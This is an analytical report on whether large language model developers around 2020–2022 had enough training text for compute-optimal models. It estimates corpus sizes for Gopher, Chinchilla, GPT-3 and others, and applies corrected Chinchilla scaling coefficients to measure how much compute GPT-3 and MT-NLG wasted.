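DeepMind's corpus, MassiveText, combines six collections. The most heavily used, MassiveWeb, is the company's own selection of web pages. Rae and colleagues list the size of each collection and its share of Gopher's training text, and Hoffmann and colleagues give the slightly different shares used for Chinchilla. Multiplying each share by the length of the training run gives the amounts below, in billions of tokens.

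| Collection | Prepared | Processed for Gopher | Processed for Chinchilla | Left out of Chinchilla's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb | 506 | 144 | 630 | 0 |
| Books | 560 | 81 | 420 | 140 |
| C4 (web pages) | 182 | 30 | 140 | 42 |
| News | 676 | 30 | 140 | 536 |
| GitHub (code) | 422 | 9 | 56 | 366 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 2,350 | 300 | 1,400 | 1,084 |

The Gopher paper also lists the corpus as having 2.35 billion documents. The document counts in its table add up to about 2.2 billion, so the 2.35 billion figure may be the token total with the wrong unit.

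The Chinchilla paper gives the number of passes through each collection, which allows a separate check. MassiveWeb supplied 45 percent of 1.4 trillion tokens, or 630 billion, in 1.24 passes. One pass is therefore about 508 billion tokens, close to the 506 billion that Rae and colleagues list. The same calculation for all six collections again gives a total of 2.35 trillion tokens, so DeepMind didn't need to collect new text for Chinchilla.

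Nearly all of Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were distinct text, while Chinchilla trained on about 1.27 trillion distinct tokens. Chinchilla, the better model, therefore used almost a trillion tokens that DeepMind had left out of Gopher's training. This is the most direct evidence that the leftover text was usable, but it covers only about half of that text. The other half was mostly news and code, which Rae and colleagues had given little weight for their size after testing which mix of sources gave the best results.

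The code may also contain many duplicates, because Rae and colleagues didn't deduplicate it. Even without the code, MassiveText has 1.9 trillion tokens, more than the 1.5 trillion that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for Gopher's budget.

But the best sources run out first. With Gopher's data mix, training would use up MassiveWeb after about 1.05 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, DeepMind lowered MassiveWeb's share from 48 to 45 percent, raised the share of books from 27 to 30 percent, and repeated some web pages.

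### Why OpenAI's mix fell short

OpenAI's corpus for GPT-3 was about a fifth the size of MassiveText. The table uses figures from Brown and colleagues, except for the last two columns, which are calculated from those figures. WebText2 is the collection of pages linked from Reddit that Kaplan and colleagues had also used, and Books1 and Books2 are collections of books from the internet.

| Source | Tokens | Share of training | Passes in GPT-3's run | Tokens left out | Passes in a run of 1 trillion tokens |
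|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 230 billion | 1.5 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 0 | 10 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 0 | 6 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 31 billion | 1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 0 | 11 |

The sources add up to 499 billion tokens. Training left out about 260 billion of these, nearly all from Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted "a small amount of overfitting" to favour their best sources, so OpenAI considered most of the unused text weaker.

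Using every token once would have given OpenAI only half of the 1 trillion that its compute budget called for. A second pass through all the text would have made up the difference, and this would probably have worked, since experiments published in 2023 showed that repeating text a few times does little harm. But OpenAI would have had to change the datasets' shares of the training mix, because the original shares would have meant about ten passes through WebText2 and Wikipedia (see the last column).

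OpenAI's overfitting rule from January 2020 also suggests that the mix was large enough. A model with 51 billion parameters would need about 420 billion distinct tokens under this rule, and OpenAI had 499 billion. The rule was derived from much smaller models, so it is a rough guide at this size. Still, OpenAI could have trained a model close to Chinchilla's proportions on the text it already had, though it would have had to repeat some of it.

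### Google's corpora and the public ones

Google also had more text than OpenAI. In 2021 it trained GLaM, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that uses only 96.6 billion of them for each token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang et al., 2021) describes a corpus of 1.6 trillion tokens and a training run of about 600 billion. Based on the paper's mixing shares, the run went through Wikipedia about 12 times and the filtered web pages nearly twice, but covered less than 2 percent of the 650 billion tokens of news.

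GLaM's training run used roughly 460 billion distinct tokens and left out 1.15 trillion, more than half of it news. Google had set each source's share of the training data partly by how well a small model did with that source, so here too the unused text was mostly the kind its developers valued least. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use every parameter for every token, but GLaM uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the ratio doesn't show how much of this text it could have used.

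LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, is easier to compare. Google's paper reports a corpus of 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens. The next table compares the corpus sizes of four models with the amount of text that would have suited the compute their developers used.

| Model | Text suited to the compute | Prepared corpus | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 trillion | 0.50 trillion | 0.30 trillion |
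| LaMDA | 1.1 trillion | 2.81 trillion | 0.17 to 0.77 trillion |
| Gopher | 1.3 to 1.5 trillion | 2.35 trillion | 0.30 trillion |
| MT-NLG | 1.7 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 0.27 trillion |

Google and DeepMind could have trained compute-optimal models on the text they had stored, but OpenAI, and Microsoft and NVIDIA, could not have done so without repeating text.

Groups without a large corpus often used the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes from 2020. At around four bytes per token, that is about 200 billion tokens, though the actual count is somewhat higher because code takes more tokens per byte. The Pile's web pages came from just one Common Crawl snapshot. A group training only on the Pile would have had to go through it about five times to reach 1 trillion tokens.

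### How little of a crawl survives

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month, but most of the text is unsuitable for training. *CCNet* (2019), a paper on cleaning the archive, gives the size of the February 2019 snapshot as 24 terabytes of plain text, or about 6 trillion tokens at four bytes each. Paragraphs that appeared on more than one page, such as menus, cookie warnings and copied articles, made up 70 percent of the text. Removing them would leave about 1.8 trillion tokens in all languages.

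Five years later, the AI company Hugging Face processed the same snapshot for its public dataset FineWeb. After selecting English pages, filtering them and removing duplicates, it kept 170 billion tokens, or about 3 percent of the original text.

Other developers used quite different methods and got similar amounts from a snapshot. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google made C4 with simple rules, such as dropping very short pages and lines without final punctuation. Google reduced about 20 terabytes of text from April 2019 to 750 gigabytes, which DeepMind counted as 182 billion tokens. Hugging Face got 155 billion from the same snapshot. By 2019, a laboratory could expect about 150 billion tokens of reasonable English from each crawl.

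OpenAI kept far less, only 410 billion tokens from 41 monthly crawls made between 2016 and 2019, or an average of 10 billion per crawl. This was partly because it removed near-duplicates across all the crawls, so a page that stayed online for years counted only once. OpenAI also used a stricter filter, which scored pages by their similarity to reference collections such as WebText, books and Wikipedia. These steps reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3 percent.

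OpenAI may also have started with only part of the archive. *CCNet* puts a single snapshot at 20 to 30 terabytes uncompressed, so 41 snapshots would hold at least 820 terabytes. OpenAI's filtered text took up only 1.4 bytes per token, which means compression had shrunk it to about a third of its normal size. At the same rate, the original 45 terabytes would expand to about 140, less than a fifth of 820.

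Brown and colleagues don't explain this difference, but they call their files "shards" of the monthly crawls, which may mean that they downloaded only a portion of each. Selecting only English pages could account for some of the difference, but probably not all, since English makes up about two fifths of the text that Google later extracted from the archive. If OpenAI downloaded only a portion, it could have found more text of the same quality without loosening its filter.

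### Does stricter filtering waste good text?

Google's filter for GLaM was about as strict as OpenAI's, reducing roughly 7 trillion tokens of web pages to 143 billion. Du and colleagues tested it by training two smaller models with the same settings, one on the filtered pages and one on the unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered pages scored higher on average, both on tasks that require producing text and on tasks that mainly require understanding it.

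This shows that unfiltered web text is a poor substitute for good pages while there are enough good pages. Once a laboratory has used all the good pages, the next-best ones may still be more useful than another pass through the best, but a comparison between filtered and unfiltered text can't show whether they are.

DeepMind filtered MassiveWeb more gently, even though Rae and colleagues thought most text on the web too poor for training. They removed pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, for example, and pages that repeated themselves heavily or lacked common English words. They avoided comparing pages with a "gold" collection such as Wikipedia, because that could discard the writing of some social groups or speakers of some dialects. This left 506 billion tokens, more than OpenAI's 410 billion, and DeepMind drew almost half of Chinchilla's training text from them.

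The choice of rules matters as well as their strictness. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues tested C4's rules separately in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The rule about final punctuation improved HellaSwag results more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30 percent of the tokens. All the other rules together improved results more than that rule did and removed only about 7 percent. A laboratory using a crude rule could therefore discard a quarter or more of its text and get no higher quality than it would with a better set of rules.

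A much stricter standard can produce better models. Penedo and colleagues used a classifier to select the most educational pages in FineWeb, which reduced it from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on this selection did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, than models trained on FineWeb. So any estimate of the usable text in old crawls depends on how strict the standard is.

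### What the crawls made by 2020 could have supplied

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page lists how many tokens the company kept from each crawl, which makes it possible to estimate how much text was available at earlier dates. The figures cover English text after filtering.

| Crawls made in | Number of crawls | Tokens kept | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 20 | 2.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
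| 2016 to 2019 | 45 | 7.2 trillion | 9.9 trillion |
| 2020 | 9 | 1.5 trillion | 11.3 trillion |
| 2021 | 9 | 1.7 trillion | 13.0 trillion |

The crawls from the four years OpenAI drew on contain 7.2 trillion tokens by Hugging Face's count, over 17 times what OpenAI kept. But Hugging Face removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that appeared in 30 crawls could count 30 times. Its totals therefore greatly overstate the amount of distinct text.

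The FineWeb paper provides a way to correct for this. Before applying their last filters, Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Removing duplicates within each crawl left 20 trillion, and removing them across all the crawls left only 4 trillion. If a fifth of the text in the older crawls was also distinct, the crawls made by the end of 2019 held about 2 trillion distinct tokens, including about 1.4 trillion from the crawls of 2016 to 2019. The real numbers are probably somewhat higher, because a smaller set of crawls has less overlap.

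A count from the time gives a similar amount. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, October 2020) described mC4, a dataset Google made from all 71 Common Crawl snapshots released by then. It held 6.3 trillion tokens in about a hundred languages, including 2.7 trillion in English. Google had removed lines that appeared in more than one document but used only light quality filters. For example, it kept only pages that had three lines of at least 200 characters and no words from a blocklist.

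The two methods suggest that the crawls available in 2020 contained roughly 2 to 3 trillion distinct tokens of passable English, two to three times what OpenAI needed for a compute-optimal model on GPT-3's budget. The text was also obtainable, since a team at Google did the work in the same year that OpenAI released GPT-3.

The margin disappears under the strictest standard, which keeps only highly educational pages. If the older crawls contained the same proportion of these pages as FineWeb as a whole, those made by the end of 2019 would yield about 0.9 trillion tokens, even counting repeats across crawls. OpenAI could have gotten enough text from the web alone only by accepting pages below that standard.

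The web pages would probably have fallen short of the 3 to 4 trillion tokens that a model of GPT-3's size needed. Adding the 1.7 trillion tokens in DeepMind's books, news and code would bring the total to around 4 trillion, although some of the news must also appear in the crawls. One laboratory would have had to combine nearly everything that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had gathered separately, or repeat some of the text.

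mC4 is also a reminder that unused text doesn't always mean an undertrained model. Google trained its mT5 models on about 1 trillion tokens and left more than 5 trillion aside. In English alone, training covered only about 2 percent of the text available. But the largest mT5 model had 13 billion parameters, so it processed nearly 80 tokens for each one, well above Chinchilla's 20. (The comparison is rough because mT5 has a different design.) More text would have called for more compute or an even smaller model.

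### Duplicates are not all wasted text

Removing every duplicate helped less than Penedo and colleagues had expected. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on samples of 350 billion tokens. Deduplicating the text across all the crawls hardly improved the results, while deduplicating within each crawl clearly improved them.

To find out why, they looked at one crawl from 2013. They had deduplicated from the newest crawl backwards, so an old page survived only if no later crawl contained a copy. Only 31 billion tokens of the 2013 text were left, about a tenth of the original by their account. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, then trained one model on it and another on the remainder. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remainder had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

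A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online for years, and so appear in many crawls. Removing the copies leaves one version of each page, from a later crawl, but reduces the weight of these pages relative to those that appeared only once. Keeping some copies has much the same effect as OpenAI's training on Wikipedia several times. The 7.2 trillion tokens from 2016 to 2019 would therefore have been more useful for training than a single pass through the 1.4 trillion distinct ones, though far less useful than 7.2 trillion tokens of new text.

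Deduplication on this scale also takes a great deal of computing. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the team could not compare all the filtered pages in Common Crawl at once, so they divided the archive into 100 parts and removed duplicates within each. A laboratory preparing trillions of tokens in 2020 would have faced the same problem and probably needed a similar compromise.

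### The stock beyond the crawls

Common Crawl covers only part of the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the wider web from the size of Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion pages (range 100 billion to 1,200 billion). The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, so the index would hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their published estimate of 510 trillion is slightly higher, probably because they combined ranges of values instead of single numbers.

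They also estimated that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't list, contains 3,100 trillion tokens, based on the number of internet users and how much each one writes. Much of that text is on social media and other platforms where an outside laboratory could not easily collect it.

These estimates are for 2024 and include a lot of poor text. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without significantly reducing performance. They also assumed that the indexed web grows by up to 10 percent a year. Together with the English share of mC4, about 43 percent, these figures give a rough estimate for 2020.

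| | Lowest values | Middle values |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web in 2024 | 130 trillion | 510 trillion |
| Indexed web in 2020 | 89 trillion | 420 trillion |
| Usable part | 9 trillion | 105 trillion |
| Usable part in English | 4 trillion | 45 trillion |

Even with the lowest value at every step, the estimate gives about as much usable English text on the web of 2020 as a model of GPT-3's size called for. The middle values give over ten times that amount. Both true totals could be lower, because the estimate starts from a count of pages and doesn't separately subtract near-copies on different pages.

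Few organisations could have collected much of this. Google already had an index of the web, but others would have had to run their own crawlers, which Penedo and colleagues note takes significant resources. OpenAI has since done so. Much less text is available for anyone to download. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a recent open model, starts from 104 Common Crawl snapshots taken through the end of 2024. Deduplication cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, or about 9 trillion tokens at four bytes per token.

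## How much performance did the unused text cost?

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the compute by training a smaller model on more text. DeepMind's original coefficients give a figure nearer 40 percent. The extra compute was modest given that GPT-3 had about a tenth of the optimal number of tokens per parameter under the corrected formula.

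### GPT-3 in the loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula estimates loss by adding a term for model size and a term for the amount of training text to a fixed minimum. They fitted it to runs on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's vocabulary, so it estimates the loss DeepMind would have got from a model of GPT-3's size, not the loss OpenAI measured. That is enough for comparing ways to divide the compute between model size and training text.

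With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give

size term = 482.01 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 = 0.059

text term = 2,085.43 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 = 0.132.

Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 2.009 nats. The text term is 2.2 times the size term, but OpenAI could not have removed most of the text term with the same compute, because training on more text would have required a smaller model. The best split of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs is 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens. With that split, the size term is 0.090, the text term is 0.085 and the predicted loss is 1.992, an improvement of only 0.016 nats.

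A difference in loss is hard to judge by itself, so it helps to convert it into compute. When a laboratory always uses the best split, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ / (α + β), which is 0.178 here. GPT-3's loss above the floor is 0.1913, compared with 0.1751 at the best split. The wasted compute is therefore

(0.1913 / 0.1751)^(1 / 0.178) ≈ 1.6,

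meaning that GPT-3 used about 1.6 times the compute its loss required. A model with 41 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens, would have matched it for 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The result depends heavily on whose coefficients go into the formula.

| Coefficients | Floor | Size term | Text term | Best split | Gain in loss | Compute used ÷ compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 1.69 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 25 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 3.0 |
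| DeepMind's, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.062 | 0.221 | 31 billion, 1.7 trillion | 0.036 | 2.4 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 53 billion, 0.99 trillion | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| Czech and colleagues, smaller runs only | 1.91 | 0.058 | 0.077 | 88 billion, 0.59 trillion | 0.005 | 1.2 |

The printed coefficients give the highest estimates, with a text term four times the size term and compute use three times what was necessary. Rounding explains part of this, since the unrounded coefficients give ratios of 3.5 and 2.4. Correcting the fit lowers both ratios further.

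The last row comes from a software check in which Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ FLOPs. GPT-3's budget is over 300 times that limit. At that budget, the fit's best ratio is only 7 tokens per parameter, well below what most other analyses of the Chinchilla data give. This row deserves less weight than the figure of 1.6, but it shows how much the estimate can change when the largest runs are missing.

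The size term is nearly the same in all four sets of coefficients. The text term and the floor differ more, and the text term is smaller where the floor is higher. With a higher floor, more of the loss is attributed to the unpredictability of language and less to missing text, and small runs can't separate the two very well.

Before the correction, several studies had already relied on the original coefficients. Besiroglu and colleagues list these, along with a popular blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, that used the coefficients to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data. Readers of that work would have overestimated how much GPT-3 lost by its lack of text.

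### Why such a large shortage costs so little

Moving from GPT-3's dimensions to the best split multiplies the text by 3.3, which lowers the text term by 0.047. It also divides the parameters by 3.3, which raises the size term by 0.031. The smaller model therefore offsets about two thirds of the benefit of the extra text.

Close to the optimum the two effects cancel almost completely, so the penalty for a bad split starts at zero and grows slowly. If a model has too few tokens per parameter by a factor of k, expanding the loss around the optimum gives

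compute used / compute needed ≈ exp[ (α + β) / 8 × (ln k)² ].

With the corrected exponents, a ratio that is too low by a factor of 2 takes about 4 percent more compute, and one that is too low by a factor of 4 takes about 19 percent more. GPT-3's ratio was too low by a factor of 11, which takes 67 percent more compute by the approximation and 64 percent more by the exact calculation. The extra compute grows with the square of the logarithm, so it rises much faster once the imbalance is large.

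OpenAI's 2020 scaling law called for a model with 310 billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, that model would have used 2.9 times the compute needed to reach its loss. OpenAI instead trained a smaller model on more text, which avoided much of the inefficiency that Hoffmann and colleagues later identified.

### The larger imbalance in MT-NLG

For MT-NLG's 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, the corrected formula gives a size term of 0.040 and a text term of 0.137, which is 3.4 times as large. With the same compute, the formula predicts that the best model would have 89 billion parameters, train on 1.6 trillion tokens, and reach a loss 0.031 nats lower. MT-NLG used 2.9 times the compute needed to reach its predicted loss, or 4.9 times by DeepMind's unrounded coefficients. The true figure could be higher, because the formula seems to underestimate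 the loss of models trained on so little text per parameter.

MT-NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, but the formula predicts a loss only 0.014 lower. Training with GPT-3's compute, divided well between model size and text, would have given a predicted loss of 1.992, slightly better than MT-NLG's 1.995. If the formula is right, Microsoft and NVIDIA could have trained a better model with little more than a third of the compute, provided they had about a trillion tokens of suitable text, three times what they had prepared.

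### The revision's share of algorithmic progress

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. To estimate how much of this came from better scaling laws, they found the lowest loss under the 2020 law for each compute budget, then calculated how much compute was needed to reach that loss under the Chinchilla law. The saving was 1.75-fold for models on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 4-fold on the scale of PaLM.

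They stopped at PaLM because Google had probably trained it before the new laws were known, whereas the developers of GPT-4 probably knew about them. A weakness of the method is that the two laws come from different text and vocabularies, so some of the difference in predicted loss may be unrelated to how each law divides the compute.

Extrapolating Ho and colleagues' trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Because such gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a 4-fold saving is about 14 percent of the total. They estimate a 7.2-fold gain from the Transformer, or roughly 20 percent, with a very wide interval from 3.3 to 45.7. GPT-3's 1.6-fold waste is only 5 percent, or about six months of progress at their estimated rate.

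Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that a single multiplier hides the most important feature of the change, which is that its value grows with scale. Their calculation is the same as the worked example for GPT-3, except that they start from the split recommended in 2020 instead of a real model. By their formula, switching to Chinchilla's split saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where the two recommendations perform about equally well. It saves 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and about 11-fold at GPT-3's budget. (Their simplified power law for large budgets gives only about 5 there, well below the full formula it approximates.)

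Gundlach and colleagues arrived at the figure of 11 by using DeepMind's printed coefficients, which exaggerate the text term, and by applying the 2020 law to the whole compute budget instead of the minimum compute for which Kaplan and colleagues had defined it. The second choice gave them a model of over 500 billion parameters, when the law actually implied 310 billion. With the corrected coefficients and 310 billion parameters, the saving is 2.9-fold. Using GPT-3's real dimensions lowers it to 1.6-fold, so the figure of 11 should not be read as an estimate of what OpenAI wasted. Gundlach and colleagues point out that they often don't know which recipe developers followed, so their estimate isn't evidence of what caused the historical gains.

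Their main point still holds after these corrections. The corrected formula gives a waste of 1.6-fold for GPT-3, 2.0-fold for Gopher and 2.9-fold for MT-NLG, in order of increasing compute. The formula also helps explain why a laboratory could miss the problem in small-budget experiments, where changing the split would have gained little.

In their full account, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 16 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the revision. They attribute 72 percent to the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Those shares depend on extending trends from models with at most 29 million parameters. The estimated total gain is 3,360-fold, but changing the gap between the two networks' exponents by a quarter gives a range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves stay fixed to the measured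 results at 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

### Was the unused text an overhang?

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that allows a sudden advance once someone sees how to use it. DeepMind's situation in 2021 fits this description quite well, because the company already had the text for Chinchilla when it trained Gopher.

The most striking sign of a sudden advance is Chinchilla's score of 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam questions, above the 63.4 percent forecast for June 2023. Gopher had scored 60.0 percent, so DeepMind passed the forecast because of Chinchilla's improvements, whether those came from the additional text or from the technical changes made alongside it.

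But Gopher, trained on only 1.1 tokens per parameter, had already beaten the 57.1 percent that forecasters expected by June 2022. The score rose by 16 points from GPT-3 to Gopher, even though the ratio of text to parameters fell, and by less than 8 points from Gopher to Chinchilla. About two thirds of the improvement from GPT-3 to Chinchilla therefore came before anyone trained a large model at Chinchilla's ratio.

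Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the forecasts, wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first year's results had landed in the far right tail of the predicted distributions. He and the experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress. The forecasters then missed again on MMLU for June 2023. Their median was 72.5 percent, which Steinhardt had called too low at the time because combining Chinchilla with Google's model Minerva would already have given 74.2 percent. The actual result was far outside their range. Chinchilla was public by then, so unused text can't explain the second miss, but a general tendency to underestimate progress explains both.

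The compute estimates also suggest a small overhang, although closing it would have been useful. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about six months for training compute. At that rate, ordinary growth in budgets would have made up for the compute GPT-3 wasted in four to eight months, depending on whether the corrected or the original coefficients are right.

Most of the improvement possible from the unused text also required more compute. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and trained it on 3.1 trillion tokens, the optimal amount for that size under the corrected formula, its predicted loss would have fallen by 0.076 nats. That run would have required over ten times as much compute. Dividing the original compute better between parameters and tokens would have lowered the loss by 0.016 nats, so only about a fifth of the improvement was possible in 2020 without a larger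 budget.

The case for an overhang is stronger looking ahead from 2022 than looking back at GPT-3. Under the corrected formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens can't reach a loss below 1.949, however large it is. A run that divided its compute well between parameters and text would reach that loss with 120 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, using about five times GPT-3's compute. If laboratories had kept to 300 billion tokens as their budgets grew to 10²⁵ FLOPs, they would have wasted over nine tenths of that compute. These projections go far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but any formula with a text term implies a limit of this kind. The revision mattered more because it kept later models from being trained on too little text than because it showed how to get better performance from the compute used for existing ones.

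### Cheaper models to run

Training is only part of the computation a model requires. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for each token of input or output, and the 53-billion-parameter alternative needs about 106 billion. After 1.3 trillion tokens of use, the difference adds up to the compute used to train GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a smaller model also takes up less memory and requires less computation to fine-tune, that is, to train further for a particular task.

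OpenAI could have matched GPT-3's loss with the 41-billion-parameter model, using 39 percent less compute to train it and 77 percent less to run it. By the corrected formula, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 2.05 trillion tokens reaches the same loss. This smaller model isn't compute-optimal, but it needs 22 percent less training compute than GPT-3 and about a ninth as much compute to run.

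For a model with many users, this saving could easily outweigh the gain in training efficiency. It also makes more text worth having than the compute-optimal split suggests. For this reason, a later study by Sardana and colleagues included running costs in a scaling law. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the study used DeepMind's faulty coefficients, so its exact recommendations need the same correction as the estimates for GPT-3.

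## Did researchers recognise the unused text before 2022?

By 2020, researchers at Google, Baidu and OpenAI had all written that far more text was available than most language models were using. Hardly anyone expected text to run short. Many also expected more text to make models better, but they usually assumed that compute would grow too. A 2019 paper by a single author, based on three very small models, came closest to Chinchilla's advice.

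Four claims about the unused text are easy to confuse: that it existed, that it was cheap to collect, that training on more of it would improve a model at fixed compute, and that it would one day run out. A statement from before 2022 may support one of these without supporting the others. For example, researchers could know that the web held trillions of words and still see no reason to train on them.

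### Text by the trillion words

Google had trained language models on trillions of tokens long before GPT-3. In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues used that much text to build n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, and the models improved machine translation. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) cite this work in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, a DeepMind paper from just before Chinchilla.

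Neural networks needed much more computation per word, so they used less text. But Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote that their goal at Google was to train "a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus". They had already used about 100 billion words of news, and thought that adding hardware would get them the rest of the way. They clearly regarded a trillion words as obtainable. However, their target was one word per parameter, which is about 1.3 tokens and even less than GPT-3 had. (Their design uses only part of the network for each word, so the comparison is loose.)

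Researchers widely accepted before 2022 that more training text helps. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) says they had "long" recognised this and cites a language study from 2001. But most such studies increased the amount of training, the size of the model or both along with the dataset, so they don't show whether a laboratory with a fixed budget should train a smaller model on more text.

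### Baidu's measurements of text and model size

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu came closer to addressing that question in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took samples of 0.1 to 40 percent of a billion-word dataset and, for each sample, looked for the model size that gave the best predictions of held-out text. They used LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a newer relative of the LSTM.

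The best model size grew as the 0.69th power of the amount of text for two of the team's designs and as the 0.78th power for a third, so a model twice as large needed 2.4 to 2.7 times the text. Loss fell by only about 4 percent for each doubling of the text, and the team concluded that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve much.

Two years later, in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used these trends to project what it would take to reach accuracy targets set by experts in five areas. Datasets would have to grow 33-fold for speech recognition and 971-fold for models that predict text one character at a time, and models would have to grow 6.6- to 456-fold. They said that the best word-level models of the day used about a billion parameters for a billion words, and that 100 times as many words would need about 23 billion parameters.

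Four months before OpenAI published its scaling laws, Baidu's researchers had written that the amount of training text should grow faster than model size. They saw computation as the obstacle, since training on that scale would have taken decades to centuries on the machines they had. Their recommendations were therefore about hardware, such as processors with more memory.

But neither paper examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. The Baidu team chose the best model for each dataset and used as much compute as training required. That method shows how large a model a given dataset can support, but not whether a smaller model trained on more text would have made better use of the same compute.

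### Komatsuzaki's case for a single pass

Aran Komatsuzaki, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, pointed out this gap in June 2019 and tried to fill it. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) started by observing that developers were training on the same text many times. The paper lists 40 passes for Google's BERT, 100 for OpenAI's first GPT, and either 20 or 100 for GPT-2, whose developers had not published the number. All three groups had made their own datasets, so they could have made larger ones and repeated them less. Komatsuzaki wrote that WebText, the 40 gigabytes of web pages used to train GPT-2, was "not hard to enlarge" because the internet has so many pages.

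To test the idea, Komatsuzaki trained a Transformer with 45 million parameters in two ways. One run made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the other made a single pass over 450 million, so both used the same compute. The single-pass run took 20,000 steps to match the best loss the other reached in 65,000, a speedup of 3.3 times. The speedup was also 3.3 times for a model with 128 million parameters, and 1.9 times for one with 18 million.

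This is direct evidence that more distinct text improves a model at fixed compute, at least when the alternative is ten passes over a small dataset. It applies less to GPT-3, which repeated only its best sources, none more than about three times.

The second half of the paper is closer to Chinchilla. Komatsuzaki plotted the loss of the three models against compute and noted where the curves crossed. The 45-million-parameter model became a better choice than the smallest one after 12,000 steps, and the largest model overtook it after 84,000. In tokens per parameter, the ranges in which each model was the best choice were:

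| Parameters | Tokens per parameter where this size was best |
|---|---|
| 18 million | 0 to 11.5 |
| 45 million | 1.8 to 12.9 |
| 128 million | 1.5 and up |

All three ranges include the ratios between 1.8 and 11.5. The geometric mean of those limits is 4.5, which Komatsuzaki rounded to 5 and recommended as a rule of thumb. His tokens were whole words, so the ratio would be nearer 7 if measured in the tokens later models use.

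If the ratio of text to model size is fixed, both grow as the square root of compute, and the paper states that the compute needed for training rises with the square of the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same growth rate three years later, but Komatsuzaki had assumed it. Three models that differ in size by a factor of seven can't show whether the best ratio stays the same at larger scales, and he hoped others would check.

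If OpenAI had used the rule for GPT-3, it would have used the same compute to train a model with about 102 billion parameters on about 510 billion tokens, close to the 499 billion it had prepared. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that model would have used about 17 percent more compute than was needed to reach its loss, compared with 64 percent more for the real GPT-3.

In 2019, though, the rule implied that developers should build larger models and stop training them sooner. Komatsuzaki estimated that GPT-2 had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter, because it was trained on the same text repeatedly. For the same compute, a ratio of 5 gives a model with about 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, trained on 35 billion tokens instead of 160 billion. That is about four times as much distinct text, but only a fifth as many training tokens. OpenAI reached the same conclusion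 about model size and training length seven months later.

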